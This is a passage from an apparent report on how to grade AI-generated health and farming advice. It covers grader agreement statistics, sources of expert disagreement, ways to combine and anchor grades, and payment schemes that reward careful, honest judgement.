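The health workers in Kano show how hard it is to pick out good advice from a source that seems more knowledgeable. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, and 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the on-site physician's. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so they chose only slightly better than chance. The laboratory tests showed that the physician's plan is an imperfect standard, but the health workers clearly did not filter out much of the advice that physicians would have rejected.

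They sometimes misread good advice too. In one case, a health worker received advice from the model to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the mistake would have done no harm this time.

It makes sense to check a low grade by comparing the grader's correction with a current guideline, a product label or a test result. The Nigerian rice experts' objection to the seed rate would pass this check. If a grader objected because they had learned an outdated drug dose, the evaluator would find the error and know that the grader needs retraining.

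High grades need checking as well, because a grader who cannot judge a claim may let it pass. Checking every statement would take too long, but an evaluator can look up the doses, dates and quantities in a random sample of highly rated answers. If many of these figures are wrong, the grades mostly measure how convincing the answers sound.

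## When local experts disagree

If one nurse accepts a chatbot's advice about a feverish child and another rejects it, the evaluator has reason to review that advice. The disagreement alone does not show which nurse is wrong, or whether either is. They may work in clinics with different supplies, or have interpreted a vague question differently. Before combining their grades, the evaluator needs to know how often graders disagree and why.

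### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose two extension workers each accept or reject the same 100 answers:

| | Second grader accepts | Second grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First grader accepts | 80 | 8 |
| First grader rejects | 7 | 5 |

They agree on 85 answers, so raw agreement is 85%. But the first grader accepted 88 answers and the second accepted 87, so they would have agreed on most answers even if they had handed out these verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

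**Kappa** = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both would accept 76.6% of the answers (0.88 × 0.87) and reject 1.6% (0.12 × 0.13), so chance agreement is about 78%. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is about 0.31. By a common rule of thumb, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, so 0.31 looks poor.

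Now suppose the graders both accept 43 answers, both reject 42 and split the remaining 15 as before. Raw agreement is still 85%, but kappa is now 0.70. It is higher because the answers are more evenly divided between good and bad, and the graders may be no better than before.

Current models answer most questions acceptably, so two good graders may both accept nearly everything. As a model improves, kappa can therefore fall even though the graders are just as careful. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes this effect, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* adds that kappa gives no credit for agreement that comes from expertise.

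One remedy is an adjusted kappa, which for two possible verdicts is twice the raw agreement minus one. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports an average adjusted kappa of 0.853 for three experts who agreed 92.6% of the time and whose labels were mostly "correct". For the two extension workers, the adjusted kappa would be 0.70.

But the adjusted figure can overstate agreement. Of the 20 answers that at least one extension worker rejected, both rejected only 5. If the purpose of grading is to catch bad advice, that is a serious disagreement, and the low kappa was appropriate. An evaluator can avoid arguing about the best statistic by publishing all four counts.

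Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but more flexible:

**Alpha** = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders and with missing grades, and it can count a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. For the 100 answers above, alpha is about 0.32. By a common standard, 0.80 is good and anything below 0.67 is too unreliable to draw conclusions from.

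For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which has several versions and estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. Suppose one grader scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter one scores them 2, 3 and 4. The ICC for consistency is 1 because the second grader is always exactly one point lower, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67 because it counts that difference as disagreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, since a gap between them reveals a systematic bias such as strictness. That bias does little harm if both graders score every model and the evaluator only wants a ranking, but it matters if an answer must score at least 4 before it is sent to a farmer.

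### What physicians disagreed about

The largest set of repeated grades for medical AI comes from HealthBench, the test that physicians mark with yes/no criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases that each paired one answer with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since they judged the criterion met 77% of the time, that disagreement rate corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36.

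Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated where the variation in the verdicts came from:

| Source | Share of variation | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Case | 81.8% | Everything else |

Because the share for physicians is small, replacing harsh or lenient graders would do very little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the share of disputed cases changed by 0.06 percentage points.

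The 81.8% is harder to interpret because it combines real differences between good and bad answers, on which two physicians may agree completely, with physicians' own inconsistency. Nobody can measure that inconsistency here because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same borderline breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Some of the disputes in HealthBench may likewise reflect only inconsistency.

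The most useful result concerns missing information. In a separate group decision, physicians had already labelled many of the conversations by type of uncertainty, so Borgohain and Mariathas could compare how often graders disagreed about each type.

| Type of conversation | Cases disputed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

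Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of a dispute by 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty had practically no effect, multiplying the odds by 1.01, although the plausible range runs from 0.82 to 1.25. This is probably because physicians who all know the evidence is weak can agree that a good answer should admit it. But when a question leaves out the patient's age, each physician has to assume one, and their assumptions differ.

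Experts disagreed most often over whether a model should have sought more context (30.0%), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%). For example, a community health worker might ask about a feverish child without mentioning the child's age. One doctor might want the model to ask for the age, while another might want it to list the danger signs in its first message because the health worker could lose signal before replying. The experts could agree more easily if the evaluator told them whether a second message was possible.

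Collecting missing details before grading should help, but probably not much, because the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

In 94.1% of cases, only two physicians gave a verdict. If 90% of all physicians would accept an answer, two chosen at random would still split 18% of the time, so a single split is weak evidence that an answer is controversial. Borgohain and Mariathas also did not compare physicians from different countries, so the 2.4% figure is not evidence that a Kenyan and an American doctor would agree about what a rural clinic can do.

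### Doses, farming practices and patients' opinions

When two of Digital Green's reviewers in Bihar independently scored the same item of farming advice, they agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses and application rates. They agreed less on practices, such as whether to use an organic or a chemical treatment, or how to time a job to local conditions. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* attributes the lower agreement to legitimate differences between regions and methods, but it gives no agreement rate for practices and doesn't separate such differences from mistakes.

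It is plausible that experts agree more on doses than on whether to use neem oil or a synthetic insecticide, because a dose usually has a published source, while the choice of product often depends on what the farmer can buy. Still, 90% agreement on doses could leave experts disputing one dose in ten. Those disputes deserve more attention than arguments about organic farming, because at least one expert is probably wrong about the dose.

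In Nigeria, clinicians and members of the public graded the same kind of answers. Moosa, Malumi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, recruited 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers in Lagos. Each answered 15 questions about women's health twice, once with their usual resources and once with ChatGPT-3.5, now long out of date. Three physicians and a nurse then rated the 1,080 answers without knowing which had involved ChatGPT. The table shows Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders.

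| Criterion | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Contextualisation | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Empathy | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Completeness | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Overall preference | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The clinicians agreed least about safety. Most safety scores were high, which can lower kappa for the reason explained above. But accuracy scores were also high, and the clinicians agreed more about those, so safety was probably also harder to judge. Keeping only the criteria with high agreement would be a mistake, because it would keep overall preference and drop safety.

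Eight members of the public who used a Lagos health service compared 256 of the answers in pairs. They found the ChatGPT-assisted answer more trustworthy about 60% of the time, and more caring and easier to understand about 58% of the time. Only the result for trust was statistically significant. The assisted answers were 60% longer and needed a higher reading level, yet the panel did not find them harder to understand. But six of the eight had university degrees, and women with less schooling might well have chosen differently.

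The two panels judged different qualities, so nobody can calculate how far they agreed. Dividing the work this way is sensible because a clinician knows more about whether a contraceptive is safe for a breastfeeding mother, while the mother knows whether she understood the explanation. If patients cannot follow an answer, it is unclear even if clinicians call it clear. Having patients say in their own words what the advice tells them to do would be a better test than asking for their preference.

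### Finding the cause of a disagreement

The same split between two graders can have very different causes, each of which needs its own response.

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An extension worker misremembers the dose of urea | Check a current source and correct the grade |
| Unclear question | A health worker did not give the child's age | Add the detail and grade again, or give credit for asking |
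| Different local conditions | The rains have started in upper Embu but not in Kiambere | Keep both answers and record where each applies |
| Different values | One doctor wants to treat a painful leg today, and another wants to prevent a stroke in ten years | Have the people responsible for the service choose, and publish the split |

To find out why graders disagree, an evaluator can ask each one for a one-sentence reason before showing them the other's grade. A reason like "The dose is 120 kg, not 150" is easy to look up, while "It depends how old the child is" means the question needs more detail. If nurses in one district agree with each other but not with nurses in the next, local conditions are a likely cause. Control items like Digital Green's show how often the same grader grades the same answer differently.

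Disagreement over values is the hardest to recognise because it can look like careless grading. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes going through the rating scales and practising together, the psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria.

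The psychiatrists' agreement was very poor, with an ICC ranging from 0.087 to 0.295, where values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Agreement was lowest on whether an answer was clear about the limits of what an AI can offer. Alpha for that criterion was −0.203, meaning that the psychiatrists disagreed more than they would have if their scores had been shuffled at random. They also disagreed more about answers that might encourage suicidal thoughts than about answers on attention-deficit disorder.

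However, the scores followed a clear pattern. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for the criterion about limits. In interviews, this psychiatrist explained that an answer deserved a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A more lenient colleague thought it was enough for the answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. When the lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strict one gave a 2 in 96% of cases, and the resulting average of 3 describes neither standard.

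Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement would not resolve the conflict. That seems too strong for this criterion. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on two plainer questions: "Does the answer say it comes from an AI?" and "Does it suggest professional help?" Whether a service should require the reminder would still be a matter of values, but it would be decided once for the whole service rather than by graders for every answer.

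Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each outlook is. But the study shows that training graders together on a scale does not guarantee a shared standard, so evaluators should compare graders' average scores before combining them. The format also matters, since individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench's yes/no verdicts, while these psychiatrists' personal standards had a large effect on five-point ratings.

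### Combining the grades

The simplest way to combine several grades is a majority vote. It is easy to explain and works well when graders are about equally good and make unrelated mistakes, but it works badly when only one of them knows the relevant fact. If four doctors in Nairobi think a community health worker can send a child to the nearest clinic, but a nurse from the district knows that the bridge is down, the nurse's judgment should determine the grade.

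Adjudication, which Digital Green and the Rwandan study both used, can deal with such cases because a senior person, or a group discussing the answer, can consider reasons as well as votes. But it takes extra time, and seniority doesn't make up for not knowing about the bridge. An adjudicator who sees only disputed answers will also never see the mistakes everyone agrees on. Including a few undisputed answers in the adjudicator's review would reveal some of them.

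Another approach is to estimate from the grades themselves how reliable each grader is. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method in 1979. For accept/reject grades it works like this:

1. Take the majority vote on each answer as a provisional verdict.
2. For each grader, calculate how often they accept answers that are provisionally good, and how often they accept those that are provisionally bad.
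3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is good.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that 80% of the answers are good. One strict grader accepts 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. Two lenient graders each accept 90% of good answers but also 60% of bad ones. Both lenient graders accept a particular answer, and the strict one rejects it. The two possibilities compare as follows:

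- **Good answer:** 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.032
- **Bad answer:** 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.065

The probability that the answer is good is 0.032 ÷ (0.032 + 0.065), or about 33%, even though most graders accepted it. The method gives the lenient graders' approval little weight because they approve of so much.

Dawid and Skene's method treats all answers as equally difficult to grade. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares it with GLAD, which gives each grader one ability score and each answer one difficulty score. GLAD suits a mix of easy and hard answers, but it cannot represent a grader who accepts many bad answers and rarely rejects good ones.

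Both methods infer the truth from the grades alone. A nurse who is the only grader from a flooded district may often disagree with the others about what is feasible, and the calculation will then treat the nurse as unreliable. Some of the payment rules in the next section are meant to avoid this by rewarding knowledge that few people have. Evaluators can also run the calculation separately for medical correctness and local feasibility, using graders who know the place to judge feasibility.

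The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that does use outside information. It weights experts by their performance on questions whose answers the evaluator knows and the experts do not, and it is designed for numerical estimates:

1. The evaluator prepares at least ten such questions on the same subject as the real ones. For an evaluation in Embu, one might be how much rain fell at the local weather station last November, and another how many dispensaries ran out of rehydration salts last quarter.
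2. For each question, experts give a low value, a middle value and a high value. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.
3. The evaluator scores each expert on calibration, which is how well these stated chances match the results, and on informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges.
4. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration is too poor get no weight.
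5. The evaluator uses the weights to combine the experts' estimates on the real questions.

With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the true answer about 18 times. An expert whose ranges contain it only 10 times gets almost no weight, however senior they are. This method would suit estimates such as how many patients in 100 a piece of advice would harm.

For accept/reject grades, a simpler version of the same idea is to weight graders by their accuracy on answers already known to be right or wrong. If graders make independent mistakes, and good and bad answers are equally common, the best weight for a grader who is right with probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). That is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one grader of the first kind should outvote five of the second.

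Performance weighting depends on how good its test questions are. A doctor who does well on questions about drug doses may not know which clinics are open, so giving each expert a single weight for all subjects could mean ignoring someone who does know. Disagreements over values also have no test questions with known answers.

When local experts disagree, it is better to keep the spread of opinion. An evaluator can report that three of five graders accepted an answer, and give separate results for undisputed and disputed answers. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that keeping all the grades lets evaluators distinguish a model that was wrong from one that agreed with a minority of physicians. This needs more than two graders per answer, but a project with little money could add graders only where the first two disagree.

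When graders disagree, a service must still decide whether to send the reply. A majority vote may be good enough for judging ordinary quality, but a single grader who gives a specific safety reason, such as "this drug is unsafe in pregnancy", should be able to stop a reply until someone has checked the concern.

### When graders share a mistake

Suppose five extension workers grade an answer and each is wrong 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is:

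10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

If five extension workers each get 30% of the questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. If they all rely on the same outdated manual, which is wrong on 30% of the questions, they make the same mistakes and the majority is no more accurate than one worker. But they also agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, so an evaluator who looked only at agreement statistics would prefer this panel to the independent one.

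Most panels fall somewhere between these extremes. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent graders a panel is worth, where k is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their mistakes:

**Effective number of graders** = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between graders' errors (r) is 0.4, five graders are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and 20 graders to about 2.3. Hiring 15 more people with the same training would add little. Hiring one person from a different college, or from a company or NGO that does its own field trials, would probably help more.

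Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether nine AI models from seven families made independent mistakes when judging how pairs of sentences were logically related. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' mistakes was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. Kohli's rough estimate for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. But those people were judging ordinary sentences, and agronomists who all trained on the same manual may be much more alike in their judgments.

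More sophisticated ways of combining graders' votes helped very little. On one of Kohli's datasets, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. As *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) explains, classical methods like this assume that, once the true answer is fixed, graders make mistakes independently. When several graders share a mistake, these methods count their agreement as a sign of skill. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes estimating how closely judges' votes are linked, which reduces the overcounting. But if all five extension workers believe in the same wrong dose, their grades contain no information about the right one, and only evidence from outside the panel, such as a field trial, a product label or a newer manual, can correct the error.

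### Anchoring grades in national guidelines

An official guideline is one possible source of outside evidence. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) criticise HealthBench for relying on expert opinion, which they say could build regional biases and individual doctors' habits into the test. They argue that the danger is greater in low- and middle-income countries, where the test has little coverage of neglected tropical diseases and its criteria may not match local guidelines.

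They propose basing the scores on clinical practice guidelines, with a record of which version each score depends on. Their plan has three main parts:

- Each criterion links to the guideline that supports it.
- Criteria with stronger evidence count for more. The evidence ratings come from GRADE, a widely used system for judging how certain medical evidence is.
- Scorers can override the guideline when the context requires it.

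If two nurses disagreed about whether to refer a child who cannot drink, the evaluator would look up the current national guideline instead of taking a vote. If the health ministry later changed the guideline, the evaluator could find every criterion that depended on the old version. If the grades were based only on opinions, nobody would know which ones the change had made obsolete.

The plan is so far only a proposal. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Mutisya and colleagues did not use it to run an evaluation. But other teams have built similar tests. *GAPS* (2025) describes software that automatically writes criteria from guidelines. *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (2025), by Mutisya and a larger team, describes a method for basing questions about care in Kenya's smaller health facilities on national guidelines.

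*Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the 985 clinical criteria in a related test, HealthBench Professional, with guidelines, mainly using a language model. The guidelines supported 881 of the criteria (89%), contradicted 28, did not mention 67, and acknowledged a lack of evidence or consensus for 9. This suggests that physicians' criteria usually match guidelines, and that guidelines more often omit a criterion than contradict it. The comparison used guidelines chosen as authoritative for each criterion, so it does not show how well the criteria fit Kenyan guidelines.

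The main objection to anchoring experts' judgments to guidelines is that the guidelines may be old, fail to cover the case, or be impossible to follow locally. An old guideline is particularly dangerous because every grader may rely on the same outdated advice. Recording the version can show that a guideline is from 2016, but someone still has to notice that it is wrong.

Guidelines can also omit important details or state them ambiguously. Elon Danziger's team at Global Strategies turns clinical guidelines into software for health workers in low- and middle-income countries. In *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026), a post on a health information forum, Danziger reports that the guidelines often have gaps, ambiguities and even significant errors that only appear when someone tries to use them with a patient. Health workers may also have too many guidelines to choose from.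 According to Qhala's *Beyond the Benchmark*, a study in Kenya found frontline health workers using more than 90.

Even a good guideline may call for tests and drugs that a clinic doesn't have. Korom and colleagues describe limited diagnostics, high patient numbers and low adherence to national guidelines in Kenyan primary care. In the comparison by Mwaniki and colleagues, Kenyan clinicians' own answers scored only 2.86 out of 5 for agreement with guidelines. Some may not have known the guidelines, and others may have known that their clinics could not follow them. A grader can't tell which from the score alone and has to ask for reasons.

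Advice can also match a guideline without suiting the patient. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on 1,536 Chinese-language items written by physicians. Each medical criterion in the benchmark links to a passage in a particular version of a source. The models scored 0.975 to 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of guidelines, but only 0.182 to 0.447 on scenarios based on real laboratory cases. They were fairly good at picking out the relevant clinical information but poor at matching it to the evidence or making a recommendation. A test of guideline knowledge alone would have missed nearly all of this weakness.

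These objections are good reasons to allow overrides, but they don't justify going back to opinion alone. A local expert could override a current guideline by naming a fact that someone else can check, for example that the county store has had no zinc tablets since August. The evaluator should record the date, because the override should end when the tablets arrive.

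## Paying for careful and honest judgement

An expert who knows the right answer may still not give it. Careful grading is slow, and an honest verdict can annoy an employer or put the expert's next contract at risk. How a project pays its experts affects how much care they take, and some bonuses give them a reason to hide what they know.

### What two projects paid

Rutunda and colleagues paid the nurses and doctors in their Rwandan study per item, and Hamna and colleagues paid the workers who built the Samiksha test in India the same way.

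| Project | Task | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | CHW records questions | Travel costs and a phone |
| Rwanda | Nurse screens a question | US$0.48 |
| Rwanda | Senior nurse answers a question | US$3.80 |
| Rwanda | GP answers a question | US$5.43 |
| Rwanda | Senior doctor grades a question–answer pair | US$9.17 |
| Samiksha | Worker writes or translates a question | 10 rupees (about US$0.12) |
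| Samiksha | Worker rates a response | 20 rupees (about US$0.23) |

The CHWs each recorded about 70 questions without a wage. A GP who answered 270 questions earned about $1,470, which Rutunda and colleagues think was probably above the normal rate for such work. They seem to count a question and all six of its answers as one pair. If so, the graders' $9.17 per pair covered 66 scores and a discussion, or about 14 cents per score.

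Paying by the item encourages people to finish quickly. A Rwandan GP earned the same for one sentence as for a full page, which may have shortened the clinicians' replies and lowered their scores for completeness. This is an inference, because the study did not compare ways of paying, and doctors often write briefly anyway. The organisers also told the clinicians to stop once they had answered 5,000 questions between them. If the clinicians drew from a shared pool, slower ones lost fees to faster ones. However, they could dictate their answers, and they had to summarise each question in their own words first, which made it hard to reply without reading it.

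The nurses who screened the recordings may have had a similar incentive. They earned 48 cents per recording whether they accepted or rejected it. Rejecting was often quicker, because they had to sort only the accepted recordings by subject and did not have to give a reason for a rejection. There is no evidence that the nurses took advantage of this, but requiring a short reason would have removed the temptation.

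A project could measure how much piece rates affect answers by randomly assigning half of its clinicians to hourly pay and comparing the two groups. But hourly pay rewards slow work. A fixed fee for a half-day session with a realistic number of items is a reasonable compromise.

### Reasons to shade a verdict

Experts can also have a stake in the result. The best evidence that this distorts what local people report comes from outside AI. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) asked 1,345 owners of very small businesses in the Indian city of Amravati to rank their neighbours by income, profits and assets. They told half the owners that the rankings were only for research, and the other half that the rankings would help decide who received a $100 grant. When the grant was at stake, the correlation between the rankings and the truth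 was 30% to 34% lower, and people favoured their relatives and close friends.

Most of the pressures on people who grade AI advice are plausible but unproven. A nurse may hesitate to reject advice that follows a ministry guideline, or an answer that a senior colleague wrote. In Rwanda, the head of the national community health programme recommended the CHWs, and the hospital director who recruited the GPs and their graders was also an author of the study. But the graders don't seem to have favoured the GPs out of loyalty to colleagues, since they scored them below every model.

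Graders may also hope for more work from whoever built the tool. Digital Umuganda, the Rwandan company that made the study's apps, also recruited participants, and its staff helped analyse the data and write the paper. It did not make any of the five models, so it had little reason to prefer one to another, though it could gain if the results led to a larger AI project. The conflict of interest was more direct in the HelpMum study, where both graders worked for HelpMum and judged its models. Neither study shows that these interests changed a score.

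Experts who fear being replaced could judge AI advice too harshly. Physicians in Kano instead rated a care plan more favourably when they believed a model had helped with it. But they were judging a tool for less qualified health workers, and might have been less generous towards one that did their own job.

Sales incentives may also bias judgements. A dealer who earns commission on insecticide has a reason to give low marks to advice to wait a week or use neem oil. In medicine, Abaluck and colleagues cite research on providers who sell patients unnecessary treatment. They add that their own study may have underestimated overtreatment because the health workers were not really treating anyone and had no motive to raise the clinic's revenue. A dealer who grades advice for a project and will never meet the farmer might also have no sales motive, but habits learned from selling could persist.

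Grading also takes experts away from the people they serve, such as the farmers an extension worker would otherwise visit. If the fee is much higher than the worker's usual pay, farmers may lose many visits. But if there is no fee, the graders will mostly be people with spare time or strong opinions. A project could pay the expert and also pay the employer for a replacement.

The simplest protection against these conflicts is to ask graders who employs them and what they sell, then check whether those with a conflict give different scores from the rest. An organisation with no stake in the tool should collect the grades and keep the graders' names from their employers and the developer.

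### The errors nobody reported in Kano

Even experts with no stake in the result may not report a problem if doing so takes extra work. After each patient in the Kano trial, health workers answered three yes/no questions about the model's feedback. They reported an error in only 0.5% of 642 visits, or about three. But in a survey at the end of their time in the study, 10 of 18 workers (56%) agreed that the feedback had contained errors.

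A worker who noticed one mistake in 30 visits would agree that there had been errors. Even so, if ten workers each noticed at least one mistake, at least ten visits had errors, and the workers reported only about three. Abaluck and colleagues suggest this is likely because anyone who reported an error had to write an explanation. A busy health worker could avoid this by answering "no".

Explanations are useful because a developer can't do much with a complaint that has no details. A better design would let the worker report an error with one tap and have someone phone the worker later for the details. The project could also ask for a short explanation after a random sample of "no error" answers, so that "no" is not always the easier choice. Without such changes, a low rate of reported errors is very weak evidence that a tool is safe.

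### Why a bonus for agreement backfires

An evaluator who wants more careful grading might offer a bonus whenever two graders agree. This is easy to explain and needs no answer key, but it penalizes a grader whose local knowledge leads them to a different grade.

Suppose a nurse is sure that an answer is unsafe because it recommends a clinic that has closed. She expects 80% of the other graders to call the answer safe because they don't know about the closure. If the bonus is $1 for matching a randomly chosen grader, she can expect to earn 20 cents by answering honestly and 80 cents by calling the answer safe. Her expected loss from answering honestly grows as fewer graders share her knowledge.

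Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives a similar example from a game in which two players earn points by giving a picture the same label. Players therefore guess what most people will say. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

A bonus for agreement also undermines kappa, the agreement statistic that evaluators use to judge a panel. If graders earn more by guessing the majority view, kappa rises even though the grades contain less information.

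### Paying for accuracy where someone can check it

The simplest way to reward careful and honest grading is to mix in control items whose correct grades the evaluator already knows, and pay graders a bonus for getting them right. Graders must not be able to tell which items these are. The evaluator can also use the results to decide how much weight to give each grader.

The bonus has to be large enough to pay for the extra effort. Suppose one item in ten is a control item, a careful grader gets 90% of them right, and a careless one gets 60%. With a bonus of $5 per correct control item, the careful grader earns an average of 0.1 × 0.3 × $5, or 15 cents, more per item. If care takes three extra minutes per item, that comes to $3 per hour of extra work, which may be too little for a doctor. The evaluator could raise the bonus or include more control items.

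Control items work well for doses, danger signs and other facts with a reliable source. They can also cover local conditions that someone has checked recently, for example by phoning a clinic to ask whether it has zinc tablets. They are harder to write for questions of judgement, and experts who notice that bonuses depend only on textbook facts may take less care over everything else.

Proper scoring rules are for experts who give probabilities. A scoring rule is "proper" if experts can expect to earn the most by reporting what they really believe. One of the simplest is the quadratic rule, where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

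**Payment** = 1 − (outcome − p)²

Suppose an extension worker thinks there is a 70% chance that the rains will start by 20 October. The table shows the worker's expected earnings in dollars for different reports. The last column uses a rule that looks similar but isn't proper, 1 minus the absolute difference between the outcome and p.

| Reported chance | Quadratic rule | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|
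| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the quadratic rule, the honest report earns the most. Under the plain difference, the worker does best by pretending to be certain.

Lehmann points out that an evaluator doesn't have to check every forecast, because honesty still pays best as long as there is some chance of a check. But if the evaluator checks only one forecast in 50, the expected reward for careful thought is 50 times smaller, so the payments have to be larger.

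Many important outcomes are never observed. If a doctor says a reply would harm 3 patients in 100, nobody should send it to 100 patients to check. The timing of payment can also distort answers. Lehmann gives the example of an employee asked how likely the firm is to go bankrupt. The employee will collect the reward only if the firm survives, and so has an incentive to say the risk is zero. An adviser asked whether a chatbot project will fail has the same incentive if the fee comes from the project's final budget.

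People can also misunderstand a good payment rule. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) tested a well-regarded rule that pays people with a chance of winning a prize. Participants had enough information to know the right probability, so the researchers could tell whether they reported it truthfully. When participants received clear information about the incentives, error rates were above 40%, and only 15% of people were consistently truthful. It therefore seems better to tell graders that honesty pays best, provided this is true, and to show the formula only to those who ask.

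### Peer prediction

Peer prediction methods set people's pay by comparing their reports with other people's, without an answer key. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023) describe a common approach that rewards the correlation between a person's reports and their peers' rather than simple agreement.

One way to do this is to pay graders for how often their judgements match a colleague's when both grade the same answer, minus how often they match when the two grade different answers. Suppose graders call 80% of answers safe. Someone who calls everything safe without reading matches a colleague 80% of the time in both cases, so the bonus is zero. A careful grader might match 90% of the time on the same answer but only 68% of the time on different ones (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and earns a bonus for the 22-percentage-point difference.

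This removes the reward for calling everything safe, but it relies on the other graders being honest. If they all approve long answers and reject short ones, their grades will be highly correlated and they will all earn bonuses, even though nobody has thought about safety. With control items, graders earn more by being honest, whatever the others do. Lehmann therefore advises against using peer prediction where the evaluator can check the answers.

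The nurse who knows the clinic is closed is still at a disadvantage, because her verdict would match her colleagues' more often if she kept quiet about it.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 to protect honest minority opinions. Graders give their own verdict and also predict what share of the others will give each verdict. They earn more if their verdict proves more common than the group predicted. The score has two parts:

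**Verdict score** = ln (actual share giving that verdict ÷ average predicted share)

**Prediction score** = sum over all verdicts of: actual share × ln (grader's predicted share ÷ actual share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n predictions. The evaluator adds the two scores and can give the prediction score more or less weight. A perfect prediction scores zero, which is the best possible prediction score.

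Suppose every grader predicted that 15% of graders would call an answer unsafe, and 30% did. The verdict "unsafe" scores ln (0.30 ÷ 0.15), or about 0.69, and "safe" scores ln (0.70 ÷ 0.85), or about −0.19. Every grader also loses 0.07 because their predictions were off. Those who said "unsafe" end up with 0.62 and those who said "safe" with −0.27, although "safe" was the majority view.

Unlike the bonus for agreement, this gives the nurse a reason to tell the truth, because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. She might expect 20% of her colleagues to call the answer unsafe, but expect them to predict, on average, that only 10% will, because most of them don't know about the clinic. Calling it unsafe would then earn her ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10), again about 0.69, while calling it safe would earn ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90), or about −0.12.

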